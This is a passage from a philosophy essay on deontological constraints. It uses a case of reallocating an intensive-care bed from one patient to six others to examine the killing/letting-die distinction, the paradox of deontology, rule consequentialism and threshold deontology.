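Doctors also often think they owe special loyalty to patients they have accepted. D'Errico, Padovano and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Decision Making in Intensive Care*, write that stopping intensive care for patients with poor prospects would violate this loyalty. But they see no logical difference between stopping and never starting, as long as the emergency rules justify both and those involved have discussed the decision. They suggest that a doctor who is not treating the patients should make triage decisions, so that the treating doctors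 can stay loyal. This spares A's own doctor a conflict, but it does not help A if the duty belongs to the hospital as a whole. Loyalty would also have to be very strong to outweigh six lives. Most people think parents may save their own child instead of two others, but a doctor's tie to a patient admitted an hour ago is much weaker than a parent's.

Some defenders of reallocation appeal to double effect, arguing that the doctors intend to save the new patient and only foresee that the current patient will die. Sulmasy and Maldonado reply that the doctrine covers a single act with two direct effects, such as giving morphine, which relieves pain and may slow breathing. Taking a patient off a ventilator does not itself save anyone, since the staff must still assess the next patient, move them and connect them. They compare reallocation to stealing a rich owner's car for a needy family and claiming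 not to have intended the owner's loss. The comparison works only if the current patient has a claim to the bed like an owner's claim to a car, which the two sides dispute.

They also doubt that hospitals could reallocate ventilators without bias. They ask readers to imagine telling a Black family that their mother, who still has a chance, must come off the ventilator because a young white man with better odds has arrived. This is a serious worry, but prejudice can also affect decisions made when patients first arrive, so the worry counts against comparing patients' prospects at any stage.

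Afroogh, Kazemi and Seyedkazemi (2021) try to combine concern for numbers with protection for patients already in treatment. In *COVID-19, Scarce Resources and Priority Ethics*, they discuss the principle of maximization, roughly that we should save more lives and more years of life. They use thought experiments and counterexamples to argue that the standard consequentialist version of this principle sometimes has intuitively immoral results, and they find it especially problematic when a hospital reallocates something it has already given to a patient. They defend a deontological version, which they think keeps the merits of the original without its problems.

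Their argument relies on intuitions about cases, so it has little force for someone who thinks Rickless's doctor does nothing wrong. A deontological maximizer also has to decide which reallocations are wrong. A rule to save as many people as possible without wronging anyone favors the six if removing A is a permissible way of letting A die, and it favors A if removal is a killing or breaks a duty the hospital took on at admission.

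### The verdicts on removing A

| View | What the doctors do to A | May they remove A for the six? |
|---|---|---|
| Every removal is a doing, and killing is always wrong | Kill A | No |
| Baseline account | Let A die | Yes, unless they owe A the bed |
| Cameron and colleagues | The same as refusing A | Yes, if they could have refused A |
| Gothenburg and Oxford critics | Cause A's death | Yes, if they could have refused A |
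| Barry and Øverland | Enable A's death | Depends on how strict the duty is |
| Admission creates a duty to A | Let A die, in breach of the duty | Depends on how strong the duty is |

An absolute ban on withdrawal protects A against the six, and would protect A against 60 or 1,440. But if doctors may still refuse patients, the ban gives them a reason to refuse A. A doctor who knows that the six are coming may save them by refusing A, but may not save them by withdrawing A's treatment an hour after admission. The ban would therefore protect A mainly from doctors who did not know the six were coming.

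A claim that falls short of an absolute ban matters more as A's treatment goes on, because fewer of the six are left to save. Once only one of the six is left, strict equality would require a coin toss, but even a slight claim from having been admitted would keep A in the bed.

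## Why keep a rule when breaking it would save more people

Whether taking A out of the bed counts as killing matters only if killing is harder to justify than letting die. The killing version of the base case, in which the doctors can save the six only by killing a healthy visitor, tests that assumption. Killing the visitor is wrong on both the killing account and the use account. But if the doctors follow the rule, six people die instead of one, so the rule needs a better defense than most people's feeling that it is right.

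### The paradox of deontology

According to the chapter *Are deontological constraints irrational?* (2011), most deontologists start from Saint Paul's teaching that we should not do evil so that good may come of it. The teaching seems reasonable when the good is some extra happiness, but it is harder to accept when the good is fewer people suffering the same evil.

Suppose the six are ill because six murderers each poisoned one of them. If the doctors spare A, the poisoners will have killed six people. If the doctors kill A, the six will recover, and there will be one killing instead of six.

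Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) gave the standard form of this puzzle, which philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If an agent does not harm an innocent person, five other agents will each harm a different innocent person in the same way, and nothing else is at stake. The question is why it is wrong to harm the one. The badness of harming an innocent person does not explain this, because five such acts are at least as bad as one, whether the badness lies in what happens to the victim or in one human being doing such a thing to another. Nozick's remark that individuals are inviolable does not help either if it means only that violating someone is very bad, because somebody will violate an inviolable person whatever the agent does.

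The paradox arises for anyone who would spare A even once when killing A would reduce the number of killings, including people who would allow killing to prevent a catastrophe. Scheffler did not claim to have proved that no answer exists. He granted that many people feel strongly that such killings are wrong, but he thought the search for a justification should begin with this feeling. He did find a justification for a different departure from consequentialism, a permission not to do what is best overall when it would require too great a sacrifice from us, which he based on the fact that each of us lives from a personal point of view. This permission would allow A to refuse to volunteer, but it does not explain why the doctors may not kill A anyway.

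Some deontologists think that the paradox rests on a mistake about what acting is for. According to *Intuition, System, and the "paradox" of deontology*, a non-consequentialist should deny that our role as agents is to bring about goodness, since some reasons come from the past or the present and not from future results. Voorhoeve (2009) suggested a similar idea to Frances Kamm in the interview *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*. People who care about friendship do not drop one demanding friend to make time for two new ones, and perhaps caring about rights is like that. Kamm disagreed. She thought that if we could protect either one person or five from rights violations, without mistreating anyone, we should protect the five. The number of violations therefore matters, and a deontologist has to explain why we may not reduce it by committing one.

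According to *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021), the deontologist must show that it is rational to object to killing without trying to minimize it. She must also show that whatever she appeals to is important enough to set against the lives of the people who will die.

### A duty personal to each agent

One answer is that the duty not to kill is agent-relative, meaning that it gives different people different aims. Under this duty, the doctors should aim not to kill anyone themselves, and each poisoner should aim not to kill anyone himself, but nobody has the aim of minimizing the total number of killings. The doctors can therefore spare A without inconsistency. The philosopher Bernard Williams expressed the underlying idea when he wrote that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves.

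Kamm came to doubt this answer because of a case in which all the killings would be the agent's own. You have set a bomb that will kill five people, and you can stop it only by killing someone else. If your aim were to kill as few people as possible, you should kill the one. Kamm thinks you may not, just as Thomson thought that the surgeon who had made his own patients ill must not cut up the young man. Ulrike Heuer, whose view Bruns discusses, accepts that you may be allowed to kill the one. Others narrow the duty further, so that your aim is to kill no one *now*, whatever you have done before.

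The narrower duty fits the bomb case, but it makes a second worry more pressing, which is that the doctors seem to care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the six patients. Bruns asks how it can matter so much who causes a harm, compared with what happens to the victims. Heuer argues that we have no reason to prevent other people's violations as such. But she accepts that we have other reasons to protect the victims, and with six victims on one side and one on the other, those reasons are enough to bring back the problem.

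A deontologist can reply that a doctor who refuses to kill A may be thinking only of A, just as someone who keeps a promise may be thinking of the person who relies on it. The duty belongs to the doctor, who owes it to A. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but the explanation now depends on A rather than the doctors, so we need to know what A has that the six lack.

### A status that everyone shares

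Kamm bases the constraint on inviolability, a moral status that A and the six share. People have this status if it is wrong to harm them in certain ways even to prevent more harm of the same kind. She told Voorhoeve that one measure of people's worth is what it is permissible to do to them. If the doctors were allowed to kill A to stop six killings, it would be permissible to use anyone that way, including the six. Under the constraint, the six remain inviolable even though the poisoners wrong them terribly, because nobody is permitted to treat them that way.

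The appeal to inviolability avoids Scheffler's argument because inviolability depends on what morality permits, not on how many violations occur. The doctors cannot protect the six people's inviolability by killing A, since if killing A were permissible, none of the seven would be inviolable.

Kamm's explanation still has to meet Bruns's second demand. In a review of Kamm's book *Intricate Ethics*, Brand-Ballard says Kamm apparently holds that it is better for us to be "dead, but inviolable" than "alive, but violable", but the six might reasonably prefer to be alive and violable.

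Kamm could answer that people do not choose their moral status. When Voorhoeve asked her why we should not raise our status further by forbidding people to turn the trolley onto the one person, she replied that we do not construct morality, and that we either have a certain status or lack it because of what we are. But then the appeal of being inviolable is not evidence that we are. We need to know what about people gives them this status. Kamm suspected that it has something to do with our rationality, but said she had not yet worked out the underlying conception of a person. Until somebody does, calling A inviolable comes close to repeating that the doctors may not kill A.

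The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that a person's status depends on "saveability" as well as inviolability. People are more saveable the more others may or must do to save them. A rule that lets the doctors kill A makes all seven people less inviolable but more saveable, so it does not clearly lower their status overall. Kamm replied that saveability reveals a person's worth only when we consider people one at a time, as when we ask how much we could take from one person, short of death, to save another from drowning. How many people we may kill to save a thousand depends on the size of the group. Similarly, someone might give up a valuable jug to save a large pile of knick-knacks without thinking any one of them precious.

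Voorhoeve answered that we might still learn something about the value of each knick-knack from the number it takes. Kamm then pointed to Thomson's view that we should compare the right-holder's loss with each other person's loss separately. In the killing version, A and the six would each lose their life, so none of the six would lose more than A. Anyone who accepts these one-by-one comparisons can resist Kagan's objection, but a consequentialist has little reason to accept them, because they rule out adding up the six losses from the start.

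### The separateness of persons

Another defense of constraints, which Nozick also used, begins with the fact that people are separate. You may choose a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, and the benefit makes up for the pain because both are yours. But if A is killed to save the six, A gains nothing from their survival, and no larger person made up of all seven benefits overall.

But the six are separate people too, and each has only one life. If the doctors spare A, nothing will compensate the six for their deaths. Separateness explains why a gain to the six does not make up for A's loss, but not why the uncompensated loss should fall on them.

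Scheffler adds that a consequentialist can take the separateness of persons seriously when ranking outcomes. The best outcome could be the one in which as many people as possible carry out their own plans as successfully as possible, rather than the one with the most total satisfaction. Such a theory could rule out ruining one person's life to give many people small pleasures. It would still favor killing A, since six people would then have lives to plan instead of one.

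A deontologist can reply that the separateness of persons limits what we may do to someone, regardless of which outcome is best. Killing A takes A's life to benefit the six, whereas sparing A takes nothing from them to benefit A. But this reply relies on the difference between using people and failing to save them, which is what the appeal to separateness was supposed to justify.

### What a bystander should hope for

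Should a bystander with no special tie to any of the seven hope that the doctors kill A? Richard Chappell argues in *Preference and Prevention: A New Paradox of Deontology* (2025) that this question is very awkward for deontologists.

According to quiet deontology, a constraint gives a reason only to the person who would break it. The doctors must not kill A, but the bystander should hope that they do. According to robust deontology, constraints matter to everyone, so the bystander should hope that the doctors respect A's right. Agent-relative duties fit the quiet view, while Kamm's explanation seems to fit the robust view, since everybody should want others to respect an inviolable person. Chappell's paradox is an argument against the robust view.

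In one thought experiment, five murderers are each about to kill someone, and a protagonist may be able to stop all five murders by killing a sixth person. There are four outcomes to compare.

| Outcome | What the protagonist does | Number killed |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which stops the murders | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the murders, but fails | 6 |
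| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | 6 |

In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Chappell summarizes the argument, which has seven steps:

1. The protagonist acts wrongly in One Killing to Prevent Five and should have brought about Five Killings instead.
2. If an agent has two options and one of them is wrong because it violates an important constraint, a bystander may prefer the other.
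3. A bystander may therefore prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. Everyone should *vastly* prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention. To prefer something vastly is to prefer it more strongly than we prefer that one ordinary murder not happen.
5. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, since the same people die and the protagonist's motive is better.
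6. A bystander may therefore vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
7. These two outcomes differ by exactly one ordinary murder, so nobody may vastly prefer one to the other.

The last two steps contradict each other, as some made-up scores show. If Five Killings scores 0 and an ordinary murder subtracts 1, then Six Killings scores −1 and Failed Prevention scores −1 or higher. A robust deontologist scores One Killing to Prevent Five below 0, which makes it less than one point better than Failed Prevention. But Failed Prevention contains five extra murders and nothing to make up for them, so the gap should be much larger than one point. In an earlier draft, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), Chappell writes that there is not enough moral room between Five Killings and Six Killings.

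The draft assumed that bystanders *should* side with the constraint, but the later argument assumes only that they *may*. A deontologist therefore cannot avoid this argument by allowing bystanders to hope for either outcome.

The argument also raises a problem for the original killing version, where the six die of disease. Suppose the doctors have already killed A and are about to give the six the cure. By the same reasoning, a bystander who wanted the doctors to spare A must think that the cure's success matters less than preventing one ordinary murder. Someone who thinks murder is far worse than death from disease might accept this, but it is still a strange view when six lives are at stake.

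Deontologists can reject several of the steps. Most often, they deny that bystanders may hope that the agent obeys the constraint, which means adopting the quiet view. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that nearly every deontologist who commented on the paper did this, and that one journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because the quiet view seemed so obvious. Similarly, you might hope that a stranger saves two children instead of his own child, and still think that he does nothing wrong by saving his own.

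But the doctors have no such tie to A. If they must spare A out of respect for A's dignity, it is unclear why the bystander should not respect it too. Chappell also finds it odd for a quiet deontologist to try to persuade others, since she should want them to act as consequentialists would. A reader of his summary replied that the deontologist could still have a good reason to recommend the rule in public, because breaking it rarely does more good. Chappell agreed that this could be coherent but doubted that it would hold for public policy.

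The philosopher Kieran Setiya defends constraints in a way that challenges the claim about Failed Prevention. He thinks that if someone will be killed unless another person is wrongly killed to save them, "the damage has been done", and killing the other person makes a bad situation worse. Chappell replies that this view gives too little weight to whether the five are rescued after the one is killed, when their lives are still at stake.

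A deontologist might instead refuse to link the comparisons into a chain. Foot suggested that the original paradox depends on assuming that we can always meaningfully compare the value of whole states of affairs. Someone who rejects that assumption can hope that the doctors spare A, and hope that the cure works if they do kill A, without ranking all four outcomes on one scale. But each hope is a preference about how things go, so she has to explain why the preferences do not combine into a single ranking. The claim that Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings is harder to reject, since killing for fun is hardly better than killing to save lives. Chappell himself gives up the constraint.

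His argument shows that the robust view has a serious drawback, but not that the doctors may kill A. A quiet deontologist can reject the second step and still hold that killing A is wrong.

### Whether the cause of death matters to the victim

In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, a driver called Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital quickly. In one case, Wilfred lies injured beside the road and will die unless she stops. In the other, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get through only by running him over. Many people think Maria may drive past the injured Wilfred but must die rather than run him over. But Wilfred cares about losing his life, and would give up nothing to die one way rather than the other. If the difference does not matter to him, why should Maria have to die for it?

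Answering that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged would be circular, because it assumes that killing him is wrong, which is what needs explaining.

Chappell makes a related argument about Transplant in *What a way to go*. Suppose a passer-by's head falls off by chance and a doctor uses his organs to save five people. This is better than a world in which he lives and the five die, so if God offered you a button for each world, you should press the one that saves the five. Now suppose the accident involves a sharp wire that the wind blows to neck height, and God hands you the wire to put in place yourself. Chappell thinks nothing important has changed. But a deontologist can also object to pressing the button, since it brings about a death in order to use the body.

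The more general reply is that a constraint governs what we may do to people and does not rank their deaths. If the wind blows away your money, you lose as much as you would to a thief, but you have a claim only against the thief. Similarly, being killed by doctors may be no worse for A than dying of disease, but A has a claim against the doctors. This shows that a claim need not match the size of a loss. It does not explain why a claim against being killed should outweigh six lives. The essay about Wilfred describes a morality of such unexplained claims as alienated from what people care about.

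### Rules with the best results

Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. It can explain why hospitals should never harvest organs from healthy visitors, and it can do so without treating the difference between killing and letting die as basic. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule allowing the practice led to 20 killings a year, each saving six people, for a net gain of 100 lives. If fear then kept 1,000 seriously ill people away from hospitals and a fifth of them died as a result, those 200 deaths would outweigh the gain. Such fear is plausible, and doctors could also make mistakes or abuse their power.

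The same reasoning can treat the other versions differently. A rule that keeps a bed for six patients instead of one may frighten few people, but a rule that lets doctors remove patients from beds might frighten more. Whether the second rule is justified would depend on how that fear compared with the lives saved.

Brand-Ballard offers a reason to think that our feelings about killing have a similar source. We have countless chances to kill people and could sometimes profit from it, but we can rarely profit by letting a stranger die. A strict rule against killing therefore prevents more harm than an equally strict rule requiring rescue. He doubts that we would still find killing harder to justify than letting die if we met drowning strangers every day and could gain by ignoring them.

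Critics accuse rule consequentialists of rule worship, a phrase from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In the killing version, we can stipulate that nobody will find out, the cure is certain to work and no bad habits will follow. Breaking the rule would then have none of the bad effects that justified it, and obeying it would mean that five people die instead of one. If the point of the rule is to produce good results, why obey it here? Yet if the rule makes an exception whenever breaking it would do more good, it gives the same verdicts as ordinary consequentialism.

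Rule consequentialists can reply that people have to learn and teach the rules, so a rule letting doctors kill visitors in secret would be widely known, and visitors would be afraid even if no doctor ever did it. The philosopher Brad Hooker also denies that rule consequentialism has to start from a commitment to producing the most good. He defends it as the best match for our considered moral judgments, although this gives up some of the simplicity that attracts people to consequentialism.

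Chappell prefers a two-level view, on which doctors should treat the ban as firm because their own calculations are unreliable. This view avoids rule worship because it implies that killing A would be right if the stipulations were true. Rule consequentialism implies that killing A is wrong even in the stipulated case, but only while the facts about people's fears support that verdict. If everyone could calmly accept a rule allowing doctors to kill one visitor to save six patients, a rule consequentialist would have to allow it, while Kamm would still say that A is not available for that use.

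## Absolute rules, thresholds and catastrophes

In the killing version of the base case, killing A saves six people. Suppose instead that a cure from A's body would save a thousand people, or a million, from an epidemic. Defenses of constraints that appeal to A's status, or to the doctors' responsibility for their own acts, include no numerical threshold, so they seem to forbid killing A however many people would otherwise die.

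Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares the surgeon in Transplant with a man called Janik. Nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston, and Janik can stop them only by reaching a detonator inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Many people think the surgeon must not kill one person to save five, but Janik may kill one to save millions. A deontologist has to reject the judgment about Janik or explain how both judgments can be true.

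### Accepting the catastrophe

Absolutists reject the judgment about Janik. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Kantian response to catastrophes, and also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron for it. Absolutists can agree that a million deaths would be a tragedy, but they think the doctors would still do wrong by killing A, and that letting the million die is right.

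Absolutists never have to say how many lives would justify breaking a constraint, so they avoid most of the problems in the rest of this section. But their view implies that breaking one is wrong even to save a million lives, and many people find this so hard to believe that they think it refutes the view.

An absolutist can avoid this problem in some cases. Some deontologists hold that a person who hastens a death that is about to happen anyway does not cause it, so a rescuer may cut the rope when a falling climber is about to drag them both down. If the epidemic were about to kill A along with everyone else, the doctors would only be hastening A's death, and the constraint might not apply. But someone whose body contains the cure is probably immune, in which case the absolutist must still let the million die.

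Anscombe thought it wrong even to consider breaking a moral norm to avert a disaster, so a truly moral person would never face the question of whether to do it. She may be right that we should not want doctors who keep asking how many lives would justify killing a visitor, but we can still ask whether a doctor who refuses to kill is acting rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Anscombe's answer as absolutism combined with impatience.

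Bernard Williams held that situations of moral horror lie beyond morality, and even beyond reason, so we simply act in them. But he expected us to do what we had to, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a nuclear holocaust, which suggests he thought there was an answer after all. His view also still faces the problem of numbers. Whether to kill A to save six people is clearly a moral question, so if whether to kill A to save a million is not, morality must stop applying at some number in between.

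Other deontologists keep the verdict that killing A to save the million is wrong, but try to soften it. They might say that a doctor who kills A deserves praise, or that she has most reason to do it once we count reasons of every kind, not just moral ones. Neither proposal helps the doctor much. The first leaves her to choose between avoiding wrong and earning praise. On the second, moral reasons favor sparing A but don't settle what she should do.

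Nozick left it open whether side constraints give way in a catastrophe. On Portmore's reading of Nozick's approach in *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), it is wrong to break a side constraint for the sake of any end wherever morality offers guidance. If Williams is right that morality offers no guidance in catastrophes, the constraint is absolute in all other situations, but killing A to save a million people would be neither permissible nor impermissible, just as a table is neither.

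Portmore argues that absolute constraints are less extreme than they sound, because their plausibility depends on how narrowly we define the forbidden act. An absolute ban on killing is untenable, since it rules out killing in self-defense. An absolute ban on murdering an innocent person to save fewer than 1,000 others is much easier to accept. Kamm calls such a rule a specified side constraint. It has no exceptions, because the number is part of the rule.

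But a numerical threshold fits badly with the reason for having side constraints. As Portmore explains, they are supposed to protect what Kant called dignity, a value that has no equivalent and that nobody may trade away. If no quantity of other goods is equivalent to A's life, it is hard to see why saving 1,000 lives should be enough to justify killing A when saving 999 is not. Portmore replies that inviolability comes in degrees. Someone whom others may murder only to save at least 1,000 people is more inviolable than one whom they may murder to save 999. This explains what the threshold means, but not which number is correct.

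### Fixed and sliding thresholds

Threshold deontologists accept that the number of lives at stake matters. The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself one in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, a 1989 article about an official Israeli report that largely defended the security service's methods of interrogating terrorist suspects. Moore's critic Larry Alexander notes in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that on this view, once enough lives are at stake, killing an innocent person may be required, not just permitted.

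Moore compared a constraint to a dam, which holds back water until the water reaches the top. He set the threshold so high that perhaps no decision a real interrogator faces would reach it. Thomas Nagel suggested that saving fifty lives, for example, might justify deliberately killing an innocent person, but he also wanted the benefit to be extremely certain, which it rarely is in a hospital.

A fixed threshold is the same for every constraint. If *T* is 1,000, the doctors may kill A to save 1,000 people but not 999, and they would also need to save 1,000 people to justify telling a lie. A sliding threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Suppose we score wrongs in points and require saving ten lives for each point. If killing A scores 100, the doctors would need to save 1,000 people to justify it. If taking one of A's kidneys by force scores five, they would need to save 50, and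 if a lie scores a tenth of a point, they would need to save one.

Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, thinks common sense favors the sliding version, since most people would lie to save a few lives but would not murder to save them. The fixed version makes small wrongs far too hard to justify. Lowering *T* to avoid this makes murder too easy to justify.

We also need to know which harms count toward the threshold. Samantha Brennan, whose account Cook criticizes, requires each person who benefits to have a certain minimum at stake, and at least one of them to have as much at stake as the victim. No number of headaches could then justify killing A. Cook replies with a case in which we can save a million people's thumbs by removing one person's arm. Brennan's account forbids this, but if doing so would also save another person's arm, the million thumbs could count toward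 the threshold. Cook thinks every harm counts for something, although headaches alone would probably never justify a murder.

Permissions may have thresholds too. A may refuse to die for six strangers, but perhaps not for a million. If A would do wrong by refusing, A has a weaker complaint against doctors who go ahead, so the two thresholds may be connected.

### Why 1,000 and not 900

Suppose that the threshold *T* is 1,000 and 950 people are dying. If *T* were 900, the doctors could permissibly kill A to save them. The 950 can reasonably ask why *T* is not 900.

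Anthony Ellis pressed this objection in 1992 with an example that Cook discusses. Hijackers threaten to destroy a plane with 400 people on board if we refuse to murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. Someone who thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right must think the acts become right somewhere in between. Ellis argued that any choice of where would be arbitrary. Murder is wrong in itself, while the case for committing it here depends on what it would achieve, and he thought the two could not be measured on the same scale.

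The objection raises the questions of how a single extra life can turn a wrong act into a right one (sharpness) and why the change comes near 1,000 lives and not near 50 or a million (location).

Moore replies in a later chapter, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd. Alexander had called thresholds an ad hoc addition that deontologists make only to escape counterexamples. Moore answers that the same principle applies on both sides of the threshold, which is that the more stringent obligation wins. The obligation to spare A is more stringent than the obligation to save six people, but less stringent than the obligation to save a million.

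This is a good answer to the charge of being ad hoc. If one of two obligations grows stronger with the number of people in danger, we should expect it to outweigh the other eventually, unless the other is infinitely strong. But Moore accepts that we need an account of stringency that does not already assume where the threshold lies. Without one, saying that 1,000 lives create a more stringent obligation than A's right does, and that 900 do not, only repeats that *T* is 1,000.

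Cook answers the question about sharpness by replacing the single threshold with a range. In his example, it is wrong to murder one person to save fewer than 50. From 50 to 100, we may either commit the murder or refuse, and above 100 we must commit it. This reflects how unsure people feel about the middle cases. It also makes each change smaller, since murder becomes optional before it becomes required, whereas a single threshold might take it straight from forbidden to required. However, Cook's view has two thresholds to explain instead of one.

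Cook sets the two ends of the range by appealing to people's considered judgments. It begins where people on average become unsure whether to break the constraint and ends where they become sure again. He thinks this is not arbitrary because threshold deontology is meant to systematize common sense. Alexander had already objected that even if almost everyone settled on a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why their intuition should decide the matter. Cook thinks a threshold deontologist doesn't have to give one.

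Cook's method also has practical problems. He doesn't specify what kind of average to use. If three people put the start of the range at 50, 200 and 5,000 lives, the mean is 1,750 and the median is 200. He leaves out absolutists and consequentialists because he thinks their views are not common sense, so the method could never persuade anyone who doubted that there was a threshold. He also allows the answer to vary between cultures, so killing A could be right in one country's hospitals and wrong in another's. His proposal is a reasonable way to find out what people believe, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are true, and Cook says that he cannot settle how reliable intuitions are as a guide to moral truth.

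Another answer to the question about sharpness is that the threshold is vague, as many moral boundaries are. Portmore imagines a woman at a party who says she promises to vote for a candidate, when it is indeterminate whether she is too drunk to make a promise. No exact blood alcohol level marks the difference, but some people are clearly sober enough to promise and others are clearly not. Similarly, it may be clearly wrong to kill A to save six people and clearly right to do it to save a million, even if no exact number marks the change.

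*How to make progress in moral theory* (Seidel 2026) examines Martin Peterson's proposal that rightness depends on both duties and consequences and comes in degrees. On this view, killing A to save 900 people might be partly right and partly wrong. Peterson argues that anyone who combines duties and consequences should accept such degrees, because otherwise, given some plausible conditions, one of the combined theories will determine every verdict. Seidel thinks this argument fails. If he is right, a threshold deontologist may believe in degrees of rightness but does not have to.

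Vagueness removes most of the mystery about why the thousandth life should matter, but it does not explain why the blurred region lies around 1,000 rather than 50. Nagel and Portmore both offer their figures as illustrations, and none of these philosophers derives a number from anything more basic. This is a serious gap, but it does not show that there is no threshold. We can be confident that six is too few and a million is enough without knowing how to find the number in between.

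### Pushing the number over the line

Alexander also argued that thresholds have absurd effects on cases near them. Suppose that 999 patients are dying and the cure from A's body would save everyone with the disease. With *T* at 1,000, the doctors may not kill A. So one of them infects a healthy porter to bring the number to 1,000, and they then kill A and cure everybody. The porter ends up no worse off, and 999 people survive who would otherwise have died.

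In Alexander's own version, the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives, and a terrorist has hidden a bomb with 99 hostages. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, so that 100 lives are at stake. They then torture the terrorist's innocent mother until the terrorist reveals where the bomb is. The man was already at some risk of injury from the blast, so the police may have made him safer.

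Cook replies that luring the man was wrong, because the police used him as a means to a torture. He adds that saving 100 lives only just justifies the torture, so it can't justify the luring as well. Saving a million lives might justify both. By the same reasoning, saving 1,000 patients may justify killing A, but does not justify both infecting the porter and killing A.

But Cook concedes that once the man is near the bomb, the police may torture the mother. By that reasoning, a doctor could make it permissible to kill A by wrongly infecting the porter. A threshold deontologist can block this by refusing to count anyone whom the agent endangered in order to reach the threshold. Alexander and Cook already agree that the theory should not count volunteers who walk into danger for that purpose. If the porter catches the disease by chance, however, he does count, and 999 other people live because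 he fell ill. This raises the question about sharpness again, which is less troubling if the threshold is vague.

In another of Alexander's cases, there are 100 hostages, each with a bomb in a different place. The police start to torture the mother, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are still in danger, which is below the threshold, so it seems the police must stop. They would have tortured someone to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid.

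Cook answers that the police should continue, because the torture was justified by the fact that the whole process would save 100 people, and this is still true when some of them are already safe. If the terrorist was going to reveal only fifty locations, the torture was never permissible. Cook is right that we should judge the plan as a whole, since otherwise the police could never finish anything they were justified in starting. But he counts people who are already safe toward the threshold, which may seem to help a critic who wants to add up lives saved over many years.

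### What happens above the threshold

Suppose that 1,006 patients are dying. Killing one visitor, A, would cure 1,000 of them, and killing another, B, would cure the other six. If the threshold *T* is 1,000, the doctors may kill A, but it is less clear whether they may also kill B.

Some threshold deontologists say that consequentialism takes over once the threshold is crossed. On that view, the doctors should kill B too, because six lives outweigh one. But if only those six had been ill, the constraint would have protected B. B would lose that protection because of 1,000 other patients whom B's death does nothing to help. It is much more plausible that each killing has to reach the threshold separately. The doctors would then kill A, spare B and let the six die.

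Johnson's account supports this answer because she thinks the constraint still applies above the threshold. She uses Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which means acting against it, and violating it, which means doing so wrongly. An absolutist thinks every infringement is a violation, while a threshold deontologist thinks some infringements are permissible.

Johnson argues that even a permissible infringement leaves a moral trace. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Janik saves 10,001 people by killing one. Each saves 10,000 people on balance, and we may suppose that each act is required. Claudia can be proud and excited, but we would worry about Janik's character if he felt the same way. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse", a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze, which combines guilt and anguish with the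 knowledge that he had to do it. He might also owe some form of reparation.

Alexander objects that threshold deontologists treat people as expendable resources once the number is high enough. Johnson can reply that Janik owes remorse for the killing, and nobody owes remorse for using up a resource. But her evidence does not settle the dispute with consequentialists, who can also want Janik to feel terrible, since a man who could kill happily would be dangerous in ordinary situations. Remorse would also do little for B, who is protected by the rule that killing B needs its own justification. Johnson's view at least gives a reason for that rule.

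The same rule makes threshold deontology look rather like consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which cites the economist Amartya Sen, we can perhaps show that the sliding version gives the same verdicts as a consequentialism in which agents give extra weight to their own acts. On the scale where each point of wrongness requires saving ten lives, a doctor may commit a wrong of *w* points if she saves at least 10*w* people. A consequentialist doctor who counts her own wrong of *w* points as a loss of 10*w* lives will also commit it only if she saves at least 10*w* people. Both will kill A to save 1,000 patients but not to save 999.

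Whether consequentialism can match threshold deontology depends on which acts get extra weight. Suppose the doctor has poisoned six patients herself and can cure them only by killing A. If she counts every killing of her own as 1,000 deaths, killing A counts as 1,000 deaths and letting the six die counts as 6,000, so she should kill A. A threshold deontologist who agrees with Kamm and Thomson will say she may not, because six is below the threshold of 1,000. To match this verdict, the consequentialist would have to give extra weight only to killings the doctor would commit now.

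Suppose that the two doctors reach the same verdict in every case. Seidel distinguishes theories that differ in their verdicts from theories that differ in their explanations of what makes an act right. The doctors hold the same theory if only verdicts matter, but they disagree if explanations matter too, because one thinks that killing A wrongs A and the other thinks that it makes the outcome worse from her own position. So threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism only if we ignore explanations.

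Portmore is willing to give up the separate constraint. He thinks agents should aim not to kill, and should weigh this aim against others, such as saving lives. Since everyone should have such aims anyway, he argues, we can explain the same verdicts without adding constraints. He thinks this also explains why we regret having to sacrifice one aim for another. His account is simpler, but it gives up Nozick's idea that a person's life is not something to weigh.

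Saul Smilansky makes the related complaint that a theory with thresholds is a mixture and does not deserve to be called deontology. Cook replies that the mixture is very uneven, since on Nagel's figure one murder weighs as much as fifty deaths. Cook agrees, though, that a theory with very low thresholds would not deserve the name. Even if Smilansky is right about the name, the mixed theory could still be true.

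### Adding up savings across the years

If a hospital kills one visitor a year and saves six patients each time, it will have saved 1,002 people after 167 years. A critic can therefore argue that the practice as a whole passes a threshold of 1,000 lives, and that a deontologist who forbids killing A this year must permit it as part of the practice.

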